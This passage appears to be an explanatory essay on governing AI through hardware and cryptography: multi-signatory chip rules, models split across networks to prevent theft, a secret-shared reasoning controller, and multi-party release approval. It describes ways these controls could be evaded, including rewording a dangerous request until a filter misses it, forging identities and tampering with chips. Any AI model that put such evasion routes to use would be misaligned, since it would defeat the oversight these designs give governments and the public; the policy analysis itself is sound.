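A more flexible system would let several governments set rules for AI chips instead of only switching them on and off. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explored this idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside a case that protects both from tampering. This processor could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

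Software alone would not be enough. According to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a paper from the American think tank IFP, purely cryptographic methods of checking what an AI system does are still far too expensive. Without protection in the hardware, there are also many cheap ways to tamper with the monitoring.

This design splits the authority to change the rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a basic version in which a few major states or groups of states must all sign each update. An update might last three months. If the signatories didn't replace it in time, the chips would lock down or fall back on stricter rules that allowed only small jobs. A majority of the signatories could prevent this by extending the old rules while they kept negotiating.

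Buterin's scheme requires unanimity to run the hardware, so the most cautious body decides whether it runs. Aarne and Petrie's version instead requires unanimity to change the rules, which lets the state most willing to take risks block a new restriction. If five states each had an independent 90% chance of seeing the need for a restriction, all five would agree only 59% of the time.

A single signatory could also exploit its veto. A state that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips might veto tighter rules and build up a lead while its rivals obeyed the existing ones. If extensions also needed unanimous approval, it could block one, so that the rules expired and its rivals' hardware shut down. Letting a majority extend the existing rules removes that threat, but with only three signatories, two could still join forces against the third. If one signature were enough for an extension,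 a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres.

Under majority or supermajority voting, no single state could block a change, but the majority could write rules against a rival, such as a speed limit on a chip that only the rival used. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto.

Aarne and Petrie model whether two rival blocs would stay in such an agreement if each valued winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power. They calculate that if breaking the agreement first gave a bloc at most a 75% chance of winning, even a 10% chance of catastrophe during the race could be enough to keep both blocs in. They call the model simplistic, and it is little help in predicting what a government would do if it thought the danger was imaginary.

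Nobody has built the whole system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives shared cryptographic control of training runs its lowest rating, "speculative", because there is no prototype and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories or what to do when one does not respond. Some components exist. Nvidia's H100 chip can check that its basic software is genuine and prove this to an outsider, but the features that protect a job from interference did not yet work across the many chips that a large training run needs.

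The same paper cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to put on enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would run for years with limited protection or none. Rapid growth would make this less of a problem. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as chip sales are growing now, and every new chip had the controls, older chips would make up 40% of the stock after one year and 16% after two. A shutdown could then cut compute by 90% about two and a half years after the controls became standard.

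Governments would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every 1,000 finished devices to look for sabotage. If a spy had tampered with 1,000 devices, these inspections would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. They would probably miss a spy who had tampered with only ten, and ten could be enough to steal a finished model.

Even a perfect chip could enforce only rules it can check. A chip can count calculations, but whether a job is harmful often depends on how somebody uses the result. *Resourced Authority* (2026) therefore divides the work between people and hardware. A group of representatives, a regulator or a trustee would sign a licence with a computing budget and an expiry date, and the chip would enforce both without an internet connection. People would have to decide whether an AI agent had caused harm and whether to renew its licence.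 For cases where they might want something milder than a shutdown, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that normally run at full speed but can slow an AI system down when necessary.

### Models that nobody can copy

Alexander Long's design splits the model itself across a network, so that nobody can copy and retrain it without the consent of the network's members. The obvious attack is to join repeatedly under different names, collect one part each time, and reassemble the model outside the network.

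Long and colleagues try to prevent this by regularly changing neighbouring parts of the network in ways that cancel out. Suppose one part multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a total of 30. The first change doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. A later change triples the first and divides the second by three, giving 36 and about 0.83. A thief who combines the 12 from the earlier version with the 0.83 from the later one gets about 10 instead of 30, so the stolen model doesn't work. The real system uses large random tables of numbers instead of doubling and tripling.

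In tests on two small language models, with half a billion and about a billion parameters, 10,000 of these changes had almost no effect on performance. Long and colleagues then assumed that a thief had a complete set of mismatched parts. Making them work again took about 60% as much computing as training the model from scratch. This is a strong deterrent, but Long's original proposal called for stealing a model to cost more than training a new one. A government that could afford to train such a model could save about 40% of the computing by stealing it.

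The tests simulated a network on a single machine, and the security depends on most participants being honest. Spare copies of each part of the model keep the network reliable, but they can also make the model easier to steal, because they give an attacker who controls a given share of the machines more opportunities to collect a complete set of parts at the right moment.

A bigger weakness is that if the participants cannot agree on a change to the model, it stays as it is and keeps answering questions. Splitting the model lets them block copying and retraining, but not use, unless the network adds a separate rule for approving jobs. If the model answers anyone who pays, a terrorist could use it without stealing it.

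The protection against theft also makes safety work harder. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the model's parameters, and that the method could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, but do not say how many would have to agree or what would make them act when doing so would reduce their own income.

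### A controller in secret pieces

Ben Goertzel would split a much smaller part of an AI system. His planned system, Hyperon, reasons in steps, and a component called the inference controller chooses each step. Goertzel considers choosing the next step the hardest part of making logical reasoning work at scale. A thief who copied everything except the controller would have a far less capable system, so Goertzel wants no single machine ever to hold the controller.

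His method relies on secret sharing, which works much like this. Someone could hide the number 42 among three people by giving two of them random numbers below 100, such as 17 and 58, and giving the third 67. The three numbers add up to 142, and the last two digits are the secret. Any two people who combine their numbers learn nothing about the secret, because the missing number could be anything from 0 to 99.

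The holders can also calculate with numbers that none of them can see. Suppose the same three people hold 80, 5 and 45 as shares of a second secret, 30. Each adds their two shares, and the three then add up their results. The last two digits of the total are 72, which is 42 + 30, and they have found this without anyone revealing either secret. In Goertzel's design, machines around the world would use a much more complex version of this technique to work out Hyperon's next reasoning step, and would reveal only that step.

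The number of machines required would depend on the danger. A simple question might need no special approval. A task that combined biology, chemistry and security might need a minimum number of reputable machines from each field, along with independent validators and a governance group. Without their agreement, the controller would not help with the task, though anyone could still use Hyperon's public knowledge and ordinary reasoning.

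Of the four designs, only this one tries to match the number of approvals to the risk of each job, so it depends on recognising which jobs are risky. Suppose the network flags a dangerous request 95% of the time, and a determined user rewords it 20 times. If the attempts are independent, at least one gets through 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and the user can again act alone. Goertzel proposes limiting how many questions people can ask and watching for suspicious patterns, which would help if the user could not open more accounts.

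He acknowledges other weaknesses. Someone might observe the controller's choices for long enough to train an imitation, or create enough false identities to form a majority. A carelessly kept log file could expose the secret. The protection would be weakest early on, before the controller had learned much from the whole network. Even if nobody copied or stole anything, a properly authorised group could instruct the controller to do something terrible.

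Goertzel had only started to work out the mathematics when he described the design in 2026. He expects the cryptography to require a lot of computation, so he would use it only for the most important choices and leave ordinary reasoning unencrypted.

### A company board as one signatory

A company's board could still be one of several parties whose approval a model needs, alongside an outside auditor, regulators from two countries and a panel of citizens chosen by lot. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might be powerful enough to negotiate their own vote on the rules for chips.

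This would make it less dangerous for a board to give in to pressure, as OpenAI's did in 2023. If any three of the five parties could approve a release, a board that always gave in would raise the chance of approving a dangerous model from 0.9% to 5.2%, the same as if one party were bribed. If the board could approve releases alone and always gave in, it would approve every dangerous model.

But a board with one vote in five could no longer stop a release by itself, and directors may know things that outsiders don't. A better rule might require approval from the board and any two of the other four parties. If each party erred independently 10% of the time, this rule would approve about 0.5% of dangerous models, and only 5.2% if the board gave in and approved every model. The developer would have to accept that the rule would also hold back about 10% of safe models, mostly because of mistakes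 by the board.

The rule would also have to bind whoever controls the hardware. If it existed only in the developer's bylaws, a cloud company with its own right to run the model, as Microsoft had in 2023, could ignore it. A contract could extend the rule to the cloud company, and chips that can't run without the required signatures would enforce it even if the company broke the contract.

### Is this still decentralised?

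Allen and colleagues define a decentralised system as one in which no small cluster of entities can exert meaningful control, so a system with three or five signatories does not qualify. Buterin's three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI hardware, and nobody could join them by buying a token or contributing a chip. Balaji Srinivasan turned to decentralisation in 2023 because he feared that a few people could cut off everyone who relied on an AI company, whereas Buterin would deliberately give a few institutions that power over the whole industry.

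Buterin nevertheless sees his approach as decentralised, because it does not rely on one authority being good. He criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. His signatories could stop the hardware but not use it, and none of them could keep it running without the others. By contrast, two of Bittensor's three keyholders can change its software for everyone.

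Long's and Goertzel's designs are closer to what most advocates want, since many strangers could supply the machines and share in running the system. But these designs are also less able to stop the system, because a disagreement leaves the model running in Long's design and most of the system available in Goertzel's.

A decentralised network could still be one of the named signatories. Its token holders might vote on whether to approve a frontier model, and the result would count as one vote alongside those of a company board, an auditor and two governments. Someone who spent $1.4 billion buying control of the network would then have one vote out of five and still need to persuade two other signatories.
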